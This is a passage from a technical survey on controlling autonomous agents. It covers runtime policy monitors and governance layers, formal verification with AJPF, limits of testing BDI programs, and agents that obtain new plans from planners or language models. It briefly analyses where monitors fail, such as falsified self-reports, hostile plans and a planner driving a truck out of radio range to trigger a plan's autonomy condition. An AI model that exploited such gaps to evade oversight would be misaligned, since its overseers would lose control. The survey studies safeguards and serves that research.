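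### Enforcing rules from outside the agent

A monitor can enforce a rule that the agent doesn't know about. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) draws on an established distinction between regimentation, which blocks a violation before it occurs, and sanctioning, which penalises it afterwards. Sanctioning influences only agents that take penalties into account, but regimentation works on any agent whose actions the monitor can stop.

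KAoS is a policy system that Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed largely at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. It uses regimentation. An administrator writes policies that permit, prohibit or require classes of actions, using a shared formal vocabulary. KAoS sends these policies to components called guards, which run close to the agents. When an agent attempts an action, code called an enforcer intercepts it and checks with the guard whether a policy prohibits it. If so, the enforcer blocks the action.

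For a truck, the enforcer could sit between the agent's program and the vehicle's controls. The administrator could then close a sector during the mission without changing any truck's plans, and the same policy would work for agents written in different languages. But someone has to write an enforcer for each type of platform, and the policy has no effect on actions that no enforcer intercepts.

JaCaMo applies a similar idea to organisations of BDI agents. It combines the language Jason with a framework for shared environments and with Moise, a language for describing organisations. As Meneguzzi and colleagues explain, an organisation in this model has groups, roles and missions, and an agent acquires obligations and permissions with its role. Objects in the shared environment, called artifacts, apply these rules, so the agents' programs do not have to include them.

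An organisation can block certain actions that agents try to take within it, such as adopting a role, but it relies on the agents' own plans for the work itself. If a rescue team may have only one leader, for example, an artifact can reject a second agent that tries to take the role, but it cannot force the leader to lead. When the team needs the leader to do something, the artifact creates an obligation, which reaches the agent as an event. The agent responds only if it has a plan for that event, though JaCaMo supplies standard plans that make an agent obey.

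### Monitoring robots as they act

A check made before a robot acts cannot catch problems that arise during the action. A truck may get approval to drive down a safe road that floods ten minutes later. Qin and colleagues therefore put a governance layer between a robot's decision-making program and the software packages that carry out its actions. The layer checks whether the robot may use a package and whether the proposed action complies with policy. It then monitors the action and can interrupt it, start a recovery procedure or hand control to a person. The policies depend on the setting, so an action that the layer allows in simulation may need a person's approval on a real robot.

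In 1,000 randomised simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, so about one in 26 got through. When conditions changed during an action, robots with the layer continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% for robots without it. Recovery succeeded 90.7% of the time.

In a comparison with five alternative designs, the layer was no better at blocking actions in advance than the others that checked policies. Its advantage came from monitoring actions as they ran, where its detection rate was 61.3% and the others' was zero. Making the layer more sensitive reduces unsafe continuation but causes more interruptions. Qin and colleagues prove that every action in their model must pass through the layer, but in the trials it missed some violations. The trials also do not establish how well the layer would work on a physical robot, whose sensors may be slower or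 less reliable than simulated ones.

### Rules that span several actions

Some violations consist entirely of permitted actions. Suppose a truck may cross bridges and may inspect them, but must inspect each bridge before crossing it. A monitor that looks at one action at a time cannot enforce this, because it has to remember whether the truck has inspected that particular bridge. In logical notation, the rule is:

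□(cross(*b*) ⇒ ◇<sup>−</sup>inspect(*b*))

The box means "always" and the diamond means "at some earlier time". An inspection from last week, before the hurricane, would satisfy the rule as written, so the rule would also need to specify how recent the inspection must be.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules of this form on language-model agents, which do not have plan libraries like a BDI agent's. These agents use "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools, often from third parties. A skill's documentation may require the agent to confirm a deletion or to validate a file before using it, but normally nothing makes the agent comply.

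When the agent is about to call a tool, VIGIL works in four steps:

1. It converts the record of previous calls into a list of events, keeping track of which file or value each call produced and used.
2. It applies the general rules to the items in this list, so that "validate a result before using it" becomes a rule about one specific result.
3. It asks a solver whether the pending call is compatible with the rules and the events so far.
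4. If not, it blocks the call and identifies the events responsible. The surrounding system can then undo earlier steps, make a new plan or ask a person.

Li and colleagues' main example is software that finds moving objects in video from a car. The agent first estimates how the camera moved, then uses this estimate to pick out pedestrians and other vehicles. In a real run, it validated the format of the final output but not the estimate. Every call looked acceptable by itself, and the output passed its checks. VIGIL can stop the call that uses the estimate, because its record up to that point doesn't show that the agent validated it.

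On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 15.8 points higher than the best competing method's. About one alarm in ten was false, and in daily use false alarms would interrupt legitimate work. Li and colleagues also examined 216 runs of skills published by companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, and confirmed violations in 34 of those runs. One violation led the team to a fault in how NVIDIA's skills fit together, which the maintainer acknowledged.

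### What reasoning and monitoring each miss

An agent that reasons about norms can avoid a plan if a later step would break one, but a monitor usually intervenes only when the agent reaches that step. If the third step of an evacuation plan takes a bus into a closed area, the monitor stops the bus with its passengers on board, whereas Meneguzzi and colleagues' interpreter would have preferred another destination before the bus set off. Monitors are also poorly suited to obligations, because they can block a forbidden action but cannot perform a required one, such as driving a truck to a town it must visit. VIGIL judges an obligation that depends on a later step only when the run ends, and by then the agent may have missed its chance to fulfil it.

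Monitors can cover more agents, though, because rules inside an agent constrain only that agent. A relief operation may include vehicles from a dozen organisations, and even if its managers have no access to the vehicles' programs, they can require every vehicle to send its movements through the same checkpoint.

The two approaches also record different information. In Tummala and Inclezan's framework, every rule has a label, so the agent's record shows which rule it broke, at which step and for how many points. It also shows the goal and mode that led the agent to accept the penalty. Li and colleagues' monitor can identify the call that broke a rule and the earlier events that made it a violation, but not the agent's goal. This may be enough for an investigator who wants to know what happened, but a supervisor who wants to change the agent's priorities needs to know its reasons.

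Reasoning about norms delays the agent mostly before it acts. A truck can usually wait the few seconds that Tummala and Inclezan's planner needs to choose a route, but 13 seconds for each action, as in the bomb-clearing test, would be too slow in traffic. A monitor has less to compute, but it must check every action, including the great majority that break no rule. If the check takes longer than the time the truck has to brake, the designer must decide whether the truck should brake without approval.

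An agent that reasons about norms can break them unknowingly if its beliefs are wrong. For example, it can send people into an area it wrongly believes is safe and record that it has complied. It may also stop following the norms altogether if someone alters its program, such as by adding a hostile plan like the one Huber described. A monitor outside the agent can still block that plan's actions. Li and colleagues design for this situation and treat both the agent and its skills as untrusted.

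A monitor also needs accurate information. If it relies on a truck to report its own position, the truck can enter a closed area unnoticed when its sensor is faulty or its program falsifies the position. VIGIL takes its record from a separate collector and assumes the record is complete, so it cannot detect what a script does internally without calling a tool. A monitor also enforces any mistakes made in writing or translating its rules.

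Designers can combine both approaches, so that the agent seldom proposes a forbidden action and the monitor blocks any that it does propose. The agent and the monitor must then allow the same exceptions. If a truck in emergency mode plans to take a "Do not enter" road and the monitor makes no allowance for emergencies, the truck will drive to the entrance, where the monitor will stop it, and lose the time it meant to save by breaking the rule.

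## What can be proved or tested about the agent's decisions

A monitor catches a bad decision only when the agent tries to carry it out. Designers can also look for bad decisions before a truck leaves the depot, either by testing the agent's program in selected situations or by formal verification, which proves mathematically that every possible run has some property. BDI agents suit this kind of checking because they store their beliefs, goals and intentions as separate items that another program can read. A checker can therefore compare what the agent chose with what it believed at that moment. For this reason, *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends giving a robot's main decisions to a BDI agent or a similar component.

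### Checking beliefs instead of the world

No proof can cover everything that might happen to a truck in a hurricane. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) therefore check what an agent decides given its beliefs. A conventional safety proof tries to prove □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, where □ means "always". They replace this with □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes", so the property becomes that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening.

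They paraphrase this as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but that is a weaker property. A truck that knows nothing about a bridge doesn't believe that it has collapsed, but it doesn't believe that it is standing either. A designer might consider two properties for the truck, where I means that the agent has a goal and has selected a plan for it:

- □¬(I cross(*b*) ∧ B collapsed(*b*)): the truck never intends to cross a bridge that it believes has collapsed;
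- □(I cross(*b*) ⇒ B standing(*b*)): the truck intends to cross a bridge only if it believes that the bridge is standing.

A truck with no information about any bridge could drive over all of them and still satisfy the first property. The second property would keep the truck off every bridge that nobody had reported on, which might be too cautious after a hurricane.

### How AJPF explores every run

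Dennis and colleagues wrote their agents in Gwendolen, whose plans have the same three parts as AgentSpeak's. They checked these agents with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a model checker, which is a program that examines every possible run of a system. AJPF runs the agent's actual code, whereas many model checkers work on a simplified description of a program.

Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program, and AJPF executes it on a special version of Java that can return to an earlier point in a run. The procedure is roughly this:

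1. The designer lists the perceptions and messages that could reach the agent.
2. Whenever new information could arrive, AJPF supplies one possible combination and notes which others remain.
3. It follows the run until the run ends or reaches a state that it has already examined.
4. It goes back to the last point with an untried combination and continues from there.

If there are several agents, AJPF also tries the different orders in which they could take turns. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains that recognising states already reached matters because the number of states often grows very rapidly. AJPF tries every listed combination, including some that could never occur, so the designer doesn't have to predict how the world will behave.

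In one example, a robot searches a three-by-three grid of rubble for a buried person. AJPF proved that if the robot believes it can leave the area, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty:

□(B canLeave ⇒ (B found ∨ B areaEmpty))

AJPF also proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited all nine squares. Neither result shows that the robot would find anyone. To prove that, Dennis and colleagues had to assume that the robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square, that it is always right about which square it is in, and that the person stays still. A separate theorem prover then used these assumptions and the result about the nine squares to prove that the robot finds the person.

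The assumption about the robot's position is a large one. In the published program, the robot records that it is in the next square before telling its motors to go there. If the motors silently failed, the robot would still come to believe that it had visited every square, and AJPF's result would still be correct.

### Errors that tests had missed

Dennis and colleagues also checked a program for satellites that fly in formation. Each satellite's agent requests a route to its assigned position, follows it, and switches to a second fuel line if a thruster breaks. The program's developers had not written it with verification in mind. They had tested it in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent introduced faults, and on physical models that people could push off course.

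Verification revealed situations that the plans did not cover. For example, a thruster might break again after a successful repair, or the agent might learn of a new fault after it had already abandoned the manoeuvre. The team added plans for these cases and verified the revised program on a laptop:

| Property | Thrusters that may break | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If routes arrive on request and work, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | None | 33 | 10 s |
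| The same, if the agent can also always repair the thruster | One | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| If route planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | Three | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The team could not check the property about repairs with three breakable thrusters, because the checker would have taken too long to build the necessary structure. Each perception that may be present or absent doubles the number of combinations, so eight such perceptions give 256 combinations every time the agent receives new information. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) still describes AJPF as particularly slow.

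These programs are small, but the errors were real, and the developers had tried to provoke faults of exactly this type. The assumptions behind the proofs are also explicit, so anyone who doubts that fuel-line repairs always work can see which result depends on that assumption.

### Proving that an agent follows an ethical policy

Some decisions have no good option, so a designer may want a proof that the agent takes the least bad one. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) built and verified such a BDI agent in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*. They define an ethical policy as a pair ⟨*E*, ≥⟩, where *E* is a finite set of principles, such as not colliding with people, and ≥ ranks them by how serious it is to violate each one. Two principles may have the same rank.

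*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes ETHAN, an agent that applies an ethical policy to an uncrewed aircraft. Its designers assume that testing or verification has already covered its behaviour in normal flight. In an emergency, a separate planning system proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, including the rules of the air. ETHAN then ranks the plans using the policy. Model checking established that ETHAN selects a plan that violates a principle only if all the other available plans are worse under the policy.

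This proof depends on the labels. If the planning system overlooked some people on a road, ETHAN might choose to land there and still be following its policy correctly.

In their later work on a robot that follows Asimov's laws, Dennis and Fisher removed the planning system and had AJPF try every possible set of labels. Under each law, either task in a pair could be labelled preferable, or the two could be labelled equal. Two tasks and three laws give 3<sup>3</sup> = 27 combinations, and three tasks give up to 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683. Checking these combinations shows that the robot ranks its tasks correctly whatever labels it receives, but not that the labels are accurate or the laws suitable.

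A policy can be unsuitable even when its developers understand the situation well. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that had to get people out of a fire at night. It followed the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology that, among other conditions, forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The developers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. People needed the lights to see their way out, so evacuating them would have meant using a slightly bad effect to achieve a good one, and the house did not evacuate anyone.

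A proof that the house obeyed the doctrine would have succeeded without revealing the mistake. To catch such mistakes, Dennis and Fisher also check particular scenarios, such as whether the house always evacuates people in a fire, by day or by night. They doubt that approval from the people affected is enough, because many of those people would also have missed the problem. The developers at first disagreed about a remedy, but now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of having the lights on.

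*Formal Raising* (2026) cites the earlier aircraft work as proof that an agent can reliably choose the most ethical plan available under a specified policy. It also proposes ethical verification throughout an AI system's development. Checks early in development could expose a bad policy sooner, but only if someone thought to include a scenario like the fire.

### Why tests cannot cover every run

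Designers rely on tests more often than on proofs. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, argue that no practical number of tests can cover a whole BDI program. They count its paths, the different sequences of successful and failed actions it can produce, and want tests to cover every one because what an agent has already done can affect what happens next. For instance, a truck that reaches a town after two failed attempts has less fuel than one that got there directly.

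The count is simplest without failures. Suppose each goal in a goal-plan tree has two plans, and each plan has two subgoals, except for the lowest plans, which contain only actions. A goal of depth one can then be achieved in two ways. At each greater depth, the agent chooses one of two plans and must achieve both of its subgoals, so the number of ways is twice the square of the previous number:

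- depth one: 2
- depth two: 2 × 2² = 8
- depth three: 2 × 8² = 128
- depth four: 2 × 128² = 32,768

Now suppose that each of the lowest plans has one action, that any action can fail, and that the agent tries the other plan when one fails. A goal of depth one can succeed in four ways, because either plan may work at once or after the other has failed. It can fail in two ways, because the agent may try the two plans in either order.

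At depth two, each plan has five steps, with an action before, between and after its two subgoals. The plan succeeds in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. It can fail at each of its steps, in 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 ways respectively, for a total of 31. The goal can therefore succeed in 2 × 16 = 32 ways at the first attempt, and in 2 × 31 × 16 = 992 ways after one plan has failed. Together these make 1,024, compared with 8 when nothing fails. The same method gives the figures for the other depths:

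| Depth | Ways to succeed without failures | Ways to succeed with failure handling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 |
| 4 | 32,768 | about 1.2 × 10<sup>52</sup> |

The tree of depth three has only 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions. Covering its successful paths at a thousand tests a second would take about 200 years. The tree has nearly three times as many paths on which the goal fails.

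Removing failure handling would make the program easier to test but much less reliable. Winikoff and Cranefield calculate the effect for a tree of depth three with three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and actions that fail 5% of the time. The agent fails to achieve its main goal 72% of the time without failure handling, and less than 1% of the time with it. With failure handling, the paths that end in failure are also hard to test because they rarely occur.

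Real programs are less regular than these trees, so Winikoff and Cranefield examined a business application from the carmaker Daimler, with 57 goals. It could succeed in 294,912 ways without failures, and failure handling raised the number to between 10<sup>12</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>, depending on how many actions each plan contained. In their comparison with ordinary programs, a program of 62 statements without loops has at most about 7 billion paths, and typical programs have far fewer.

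The counts assume that every plan in the tree is applicable when the agent needs it. A pair like Immediate-Response and Delay-Response, whose context conditions exclude each other, would add fewer paths than if both were applicable. Counting paths also ignores the values of variables. If a truck can visit any of 50 towns by the same steps, all 50 trips count as one path, so tests that covered every path could still leave most of a library's plan instances untested.

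### Testing less, or checking in parts

Testers can use the weaker "all edges" standard, which requires tests to take each branch of the program at least once but not to cover every path. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, calculates that 141 tests are enough for the tree with 62 actions. A tree with 363 actions needs 6,391, compared with more than 10<sup>107</sup> to cover every path. BDI programs are still mostly harder to test than ordinary ones by this standard. An ordinary program of 62 statements, with a realistic share of them handling errors, needs at most 122 tests.

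These numbers are manageable, but such tests could easily miss the errors in the satellite program. One test might break a thruster and another might repair it, without any test breaking the same thruster twice. Winikoff regards the standard as a minimum and acknowledges the argument for covering every path when an agent's history matters.

Another approach is to test each goal by itself. If a tester could treat every subgoal as a single step that either succeeds or fails, the 21 goals in the tree of depth three would have only 406 paths in total. This is risky because two successful visits to a town can leave the truck with different amounts of fuel, and the next subgoal may succeed after one visit but not the other. Winikoff and Cranefield therefore think that a tester learns little about a goal by testing its subgoals.

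Verification results for separate parts of a system combine better than test results, because a proof about one part can cover everything that part might encounter. Dennis and colleagues give an example in which one robot searches for people and another lifts rubble off them. They proved separately that the searcher sends a message whenever it finds someone, and that whenever the lifter receives such a message, it eventually believes the person is free. Together, these proofs show that if messages always arrive, the lifter eventually believes that each person the searcher finds is free. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) applies this idea to the parts of a single robot, using AJPF to check that a Gwendolen agent meets the guarantees in its contract.

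Designers can also check the agent while it runs. A runtime monitor has to check only the path the agent takes, not the trillions of others it could have taken. Winikoff and Cranefield recommend such safeguards where mistakes could be serious, and compare them to giving a pilot a co-pilot. In *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016), the agent does some of the checking itself. Before it chooses, it queries a probabilistic model of its own program to see where each choice might lead. These predictions can only be as good as the probabilities in the model.

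### A design for robots in hazardous places

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design that combines verification with explanations. A BDI agent makes the robot's main decisions, while machine learning does narrower jobs such as recognising objects in images. The agent and a program called the Explainer form the Central Executive, which receives all the information in the system. The Explainer stores sensor readings, the beliefs they produced and the plans those beliefs triggered. If the agent is written in Gwendolen, AJPF can check its code before the mission without slowing the agent down.

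One example is a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store and must keep a set distance from the storage drums. It sets out for waypoint B, detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. When the operator asks why, the Explainer can trace the change of plan back to the sensor reading and show an image of the obstacle. The operator can then judge whether the obstacle was really there, which AJPF cannot do.

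A safety inspector could also ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a drum. The Explainer would have the agent evaluate the instruction without moving the rover and report that X is inside the forbidden distance on its map. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest testing each safety rule this way before attaching the software to a robot.

A dry run covers one instruction under one set of beliefs. The rover might refuse to go to X today but agree tomorrow if its map were wrong. AJPF could prove more generally that the rover never selects a waypoint it believes is too close to a drum. Someone would still have to test the map and the sensors.

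Luckcuck and colleagues have not yet built the system, and dry runs would require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle. The designers would also have to prevent dry runs from changing the agent's real beliefs, since many plans, such as TIGER's Immediate-Response, start by changing beliefs. Luckcuck and colleagues expect the design to work for robots that learn new plans, provided that the agent and the Explainer can both read them. However, AJPF's results would cover only the plans in the library when it ran.

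## What changes when the agent can obtain new plans

Suppose a truck has to find out about a town, but a landslide has blocked the only road and the truck has lost radio contact. Its library contains two plans for this goal: Visit, which requires an open road, and Ask, which requires radio contact. Neither plan is applicable, so the goal fails. The truck might have been able to clear the road with tools from a depot, but nobody wrote a plan for that.

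Designers cannot foresee every combination of obstacles when they write plans, but they can let the agent obtain new plans while it runs, from a planning algorithm, a repair procedure or a language model. This goes further than learning when to use a stored plan, because the agent can then do things that no designer wrote down.

An agent that can obtain new plans can handle more situations, but people can no longer review in advance everything it might do. Suppose a truck has ten primitive actions and a library of 20 plans. A supervisor can read all 20 before the mission. A planner that may chain up to six actions has 1,111,110 sequences to choose from, even before it fills in any variables. Many would be impossible to carry out, but nobody could read through the rest.

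### Searching for a missing plan

First-principles planning builds a new plan by search. The planner needs the agent's current beliefs, a goal, and a description of what each action requires and causes. For the truck, the descriptions might be:

```
drive(A, B)   requires: at(A), open(A, B)    causes: at(B), not at(A)
load(D)       requires: at(D), depot(D)      causes: have-tools
clear(A, B)   requires: at(A), have-tools    causes: open(A, B)
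```

The truck is at P, the town is Q and the depot is D. If the road between P and D is open in both directions, the planner can find a sequence that opens the road to the town:

```
drive(P, D); load(D); drive(D, P); clear(P, Q)
```

Visit is then applicable, and the truck can go back to using its library.

Xu, Lumley and colleagues, in *A Practical Operational Semantics for Classical Planning in BDI Agents*, specify when a BDI agent should call such a planner:

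- An action's precondition fails and the agent has no alternative left. The planner's goal is then to make the precondition true.
- A goal has relevant plans but none is applicable. The planner's goal is then the context condition of one of those plans.
- A programmer has written a call to the planner into a plan's body.

In the first two cases, the planner only removes an obstacle, and the agent then continues with a plan its designers wrote, so the unreviewed part stays small. However, the planner needs to be given a context condition to aim for. Xu and colleagues' version for Jason uses the first relevant plan's condition by default. The truck therefore tries to regain radio contact if Ask comes first, or to open the road if Visit comes first, even if the other would be far easier. Xu and colleagues suggest searching for the closest achievable condition, but leave this to future work.

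Treating a context condition as a goal can also defeat the condition's purpose. Suppose a designer wants a truck to choose its own staging base only when it cannot reach its supervisor, so the plan for choosing a base has loss of radio contact as its context condition. If the truck is in contact and no other plan is applicable, the planner could make the condition true by driving the truck out of range. To prevent this, the designer would have to mark which conditions the planner may try to bring about.

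Xu and colleagues prove that their agent always has a rule to follow after it calls the planner, whether or not the planner finds a solution. The proof does not limit how long the search takes. Their timing tests, which used randomly generated data, left out the search, which is the slowest part, and measured only the time needed to pass information between the agent and the planner. Translating 1,000 beliefs took less than 35 milliseconds, and adopting a plan of fewer than 100 actions took about a millisecond or less.

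The planner can return a whole plan or one action at a time. Xu and colleagues recommend the second method when the world changes quickly, because the agent can plan each step from its latest beliefs. But then no complete plan exists for a person or program to check before the truck sets off.

### One program for many goals

Meneguzzi, Pereira and Oren (2025), in *Generalised BDI Planning*, remove the plan library altogether. Their agent, GePetto, relies on generalised planning, which looks for one program that solves a whole set of related problems. Such a program can contain loops and conditional jumps as well as actions. For a warehouse robot, it might be:

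```
for each package p:
    go to p; pick up p; pack p; take p to its dispatch point
```

GePetto has a list of desires, each with a condition that makes it relevant. It works through them as follows:

1. It keeps the desires that are relevant and that it has not yet achieved.
2. It discards those that it can show to be unachievable, either by running a planner or by making a quick estimate.
3. It looks for a group of the remaining desires that a single program can achieve. Each desire in the group becomes an intention with the program attached.
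4. To pursue an intention, it runs the program on its current beliefs, which produces a list of actions for that goal.
5. If an action fails, it runs the program again from the new situation. If this produces no new list, it drops the intention.

Running an existing program takes much less computation than searching for a new one, so GePetto produces a list of actions only when it needs one.

The third step could be slow, because 25 desires can form more than 33 million groups. The published definition allows any group for which a program exists, so it could leave out an urgent desire. Desires can have preference values, but the published algorithm does not use them. Under that algorithm, the agent also considers new desires only when it has no intentions left. A truck that followed it exactly would finish or give up all its surveys before considering a medical emergency, so a designer would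 have to add something like Bratman and colleagues' filter override.

GePetto's planning model assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant and that each action has a predictable effect. The world may change between plans, but the planner does not predict those changes. These assumptions fit a controlled setting such as a factory better than an unpredictable one such as a hurricane.

The first experiment used a simulated warehouse with 15 locations, in which the agent had to pack items and take them to their dispatch points. There were 10 to 50 packages and boxes, and 5 to 25 desires. Nothing went wrong during a run. GePetto called its planner once, because one program covered every desire. An otherwise similar agent with a classical planner called it once for each desire and spent much longer planning in total.

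The second experiment used a simulated factory with ten processing units. Each of 10 to 50 blocks had to pass through three of the units. On each step, there was a 20% chance that a unit would break down for six steps. Finding a program from scratch took orders of magnitude longer than classical planning, so Meneguzzi and colleagues generated a plan sketch, or partly completed program, before the experiment, and GePetto's planner only had to repair it. With the sketch, GePetto made fewer planner calls than the classical agent, spent less time reasoning and left fewer intentions unfinished.

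The sketch makes the second comparison less informative, because only GePetto had done part of its planning in advance. The experiment still shows that designers can prepare the outline of a program and let the agent complete it. This compromise between a fixed library and unrestricted planning gives people something to review.

Meneguzzi and colleagues also argue that GePetto automatically has seven properties that theorists expect of intentions. One is that an agent need not intend the side effects of what it does. A planner satisfies this easily, since it plans only for the goal it receives. This should worry a supervisor, because the planner will send the truck to take the tools at the depot if nothing in the action descriptions or the goal indicates that they belong to a medical team. GePetto does not reason about norms, which Meneguzzi and colleagues leave to future work.

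### Writing every plan in advance

Léveillé's tool, ATLantis, generates plans before the agent runs. The user describes the environment and the effects of each agent's actions, and states the goal in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). In this logic, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ means that the group of agents A has a strategy that eventually makes φ true, whatever the other agents do. A model checker looks for such a strategy, and if it finds one, ATLantis turns it into AgentSpeak plans.

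Léveillé demonstrates the tool on a game in which two agents search for treasure on a grid of four rows and three columns. They must both mine at the treasure's location at the same time, and each can mine only once. At first, neither is sure where the other is. With X for "in the next step", their goal is roughly:

⟨⟨both⟩⟩F(both at the treasure ∧ neither has mined ∧ ⟨⟨both⟩⟩X treasure taken)

ATLantis generates a plan for each belief an agent might hold about the two positions. The agent may know a position's row or column, or consider several values possible. The four row values form 15 non-empty sets and the three column values form seven, so there are 15 × 7 = 105 possible beliefs about one position and 105² = 11,025 about both. ATLantis generated all 11,025 plans for one agent, and took just under five minutes to generate the results for the game.

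Only one of these plans applies at a time, so the agent needs no rule for choosing between them. When its beliefs change, it drops its current plan and selects the one that matches its new beliefs. In the demonstration, the agents reached the treasure together, although one plan included a move into the edge of the grid. This can happen because the model checker returns any strategy that works, even if it wastes a move.

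These plans contain specific values where a designer would have used variables, so the library grows quickly. A third agent would raise the number of combinations to 105³, or more than a million. Designers have all the plans before the mission and can check them with a program, but nobody would read 11,025 plans individually. The plans also depend on an accurate model in which the outcome of every action is certain. The model checker assumes that every agent except the one receiving the plans knows the whole state of the environment. Léveillé has tried ATLantis only on this game.

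### Repairing a plan when an action changes

A plan can also stop working because one of its actions no longer does what its designers expected. *Updating Action Descriptions and Plans for Cognitive Agents* (2023) proposes a way for an agent written in Gwendolen to detect this and repair its plans. The agent logs the result of each action and compares it with the action's description. If an action has failed too many times recently, the agent uses the log to work out a new description, giving more weight to recent failures.

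For example, a robot patrols four numbered waypoints, and an obstacle appears between waypoints 0 and 1. The log for the action move(0, 1) contains four failures. In the first two, the robot ended up at waypoint 3, and in the last two, it did not move. The failures are weighted 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order, so "arrives at 3" scores 1 + 2 = 3 and "stays put" scores 3 + 4 = 7. Because the second score is higher, the agent concludes that the action now has no effect.

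If all four failures had ended at waypoint 3, the agent would have concluded that move(0, 1) leads there. A planner would then look for a way to get from 0 to 1 using the new description, and might replace the action with:

```
move(0, 1); move(3, 1)
```

The first step still has its old name but now takes the robot to waypoint 3. The second takes it from there to waypoint 1.

In a simulated test with five waypoints, move(0, 1) took the agent from waypoint 0 to waypoint 2 instead of waypoint 1. The agent always had the four moves in its patrol plan, and each other move was available with a probability that the researchers varied. When that probability was 10%, the agent repaired its plan in three of ten runs. At probabilities of 50% or more, it succeeded in at least nine of ten. The repaired plans could be roundabout, and in one run the agent replaced a single move with three.

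The method cannot yet handle variables, so an agent that learned about one blocked road could not apply what it learned to similar roads. Each patch must also reproduce every effect of the old action, even those the plan doesn't need, and may have side effects that prevent a later step.

The patches come from a method in an earlier paper by Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher, *Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents*. The method defines when an agent may replace the body of a plan. Their notation is {pre} body {post}, where "pre" must hold before the plan starts and "post" must hold when it ends. A new body is acceptable if, whenever "pre" holds at the start, each step's preconditions hold when the agent reaches it and "post" holds at the end.

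The example is a Mars rover that collects a rock sample, drives to another waypoint and transmits its data. If an obstacle blocks the direct route, the rover may go through a third waypoint. The route does not matter under the definition, because the plan's purpose is to transmit the data, but it would matter to a supervisor if the third waypoint were in a forbidden area. The definition also assumes that, while the plan runs, nothing else changes the world and the rover does not work on other intentions.

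### What language models can do in a BDI agent

A conventional planner needs someone to describe each action precisely, whereas a language model can propose a plan from an ordinary description of the problem. Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025) extend AgentSpeak(L) so that an agent can request new plans from a language model while it runs. They built a prototype with JaKtA, a BDI technology, and assessed the plans that different kinds of language model produced.

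Language models can also help an agent use the plans it already has. The NatBDI interpreter stores beliefs and context conditions as ordinary sentences, and uses a language model to check whether the beliefs imply the condition. Suppose a plan requires that the road to a town be passable, and the truck believes that two lorries arrived from the town this morning. An exact comparison would not connect these sentences. A language model might infer that the road is passable, but it could be wrong, for instance if the lorries took another road. Whether a context condition holds therefore depends on the model's inference instead of a fixed test.

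If NatBDI finds no applicable plan, it falls back on behaviour it has learned by trial and error. A supervisor who had read every plan in the library would still not know what the agent might do in that case.

It is safer to have a language model choose among plans that the interpreter has already found applicable. A poor choice might waste time or set the wrong priority, but the agent would still be following a plan its designers wrote. Errors in matching context conditions are more serious, because the agent may start a plan in a situation its designers meant to exclude. A model that writes plans can introduce steps nobody considered.

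A designer who uses a language model still has reason to store the agent's beliefs separately. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that telling a language model a new fact does not permanently revise what it has learned. The fact affects only the current session, and retraining is expensive. A BDI agent can delete its belief that a bridge is standing and give the model the corrected beliefs each time it asks for a plan, although the model may not use them properly.

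### A test of planning by language models

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) examined how well language models plan without help from a conventional planner. Its 50 tasks, written in ordinary language, included stacking blocks, delivering packages, assigning work to computer servers and moving hospital patients between beds. Ten had no solution. A program checked every action against a hidden formal model of the task, so the results did not depend on whether a plan looked reasonable.

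The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Much stronger models now exist, so the scores do not describe the current frontier. The researchers left out models trained for long reasoning because they wanted to test prompting methods designed for models without that training.

In 1,200 of the 1,800 episodes, the model worked offline and had to submit a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the other 600, it worked online, calling tools to inspect the situation and act one step at a time. An action whose preconditions did not hold ended the episode, as it might where such an action would be unsafe.

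| Measure | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Best result on the 40 solvable tasks | 77.5% | 40% |
| Unsolvable tasks recognised, all models and methods | 22 of 240 | 10 of 120 |

GPT-4o achieved the best results both offline, where it wrote out its reasoning before giving a plan, and online, where it alternated between reasoning and calling a tool. Both results are uncertain because there were only 40 solvable tasks, each run once. The 95% intervals are 65–90% offline and 25–55% online.

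Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think online agents probably did worse than the same model offline because they committed to single actions before they had a complete plan. An online agent could have made a complete plan first and then carried it out. Agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. The researchers compare these agents with Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents, which finish their plans without stopping to reconsider.

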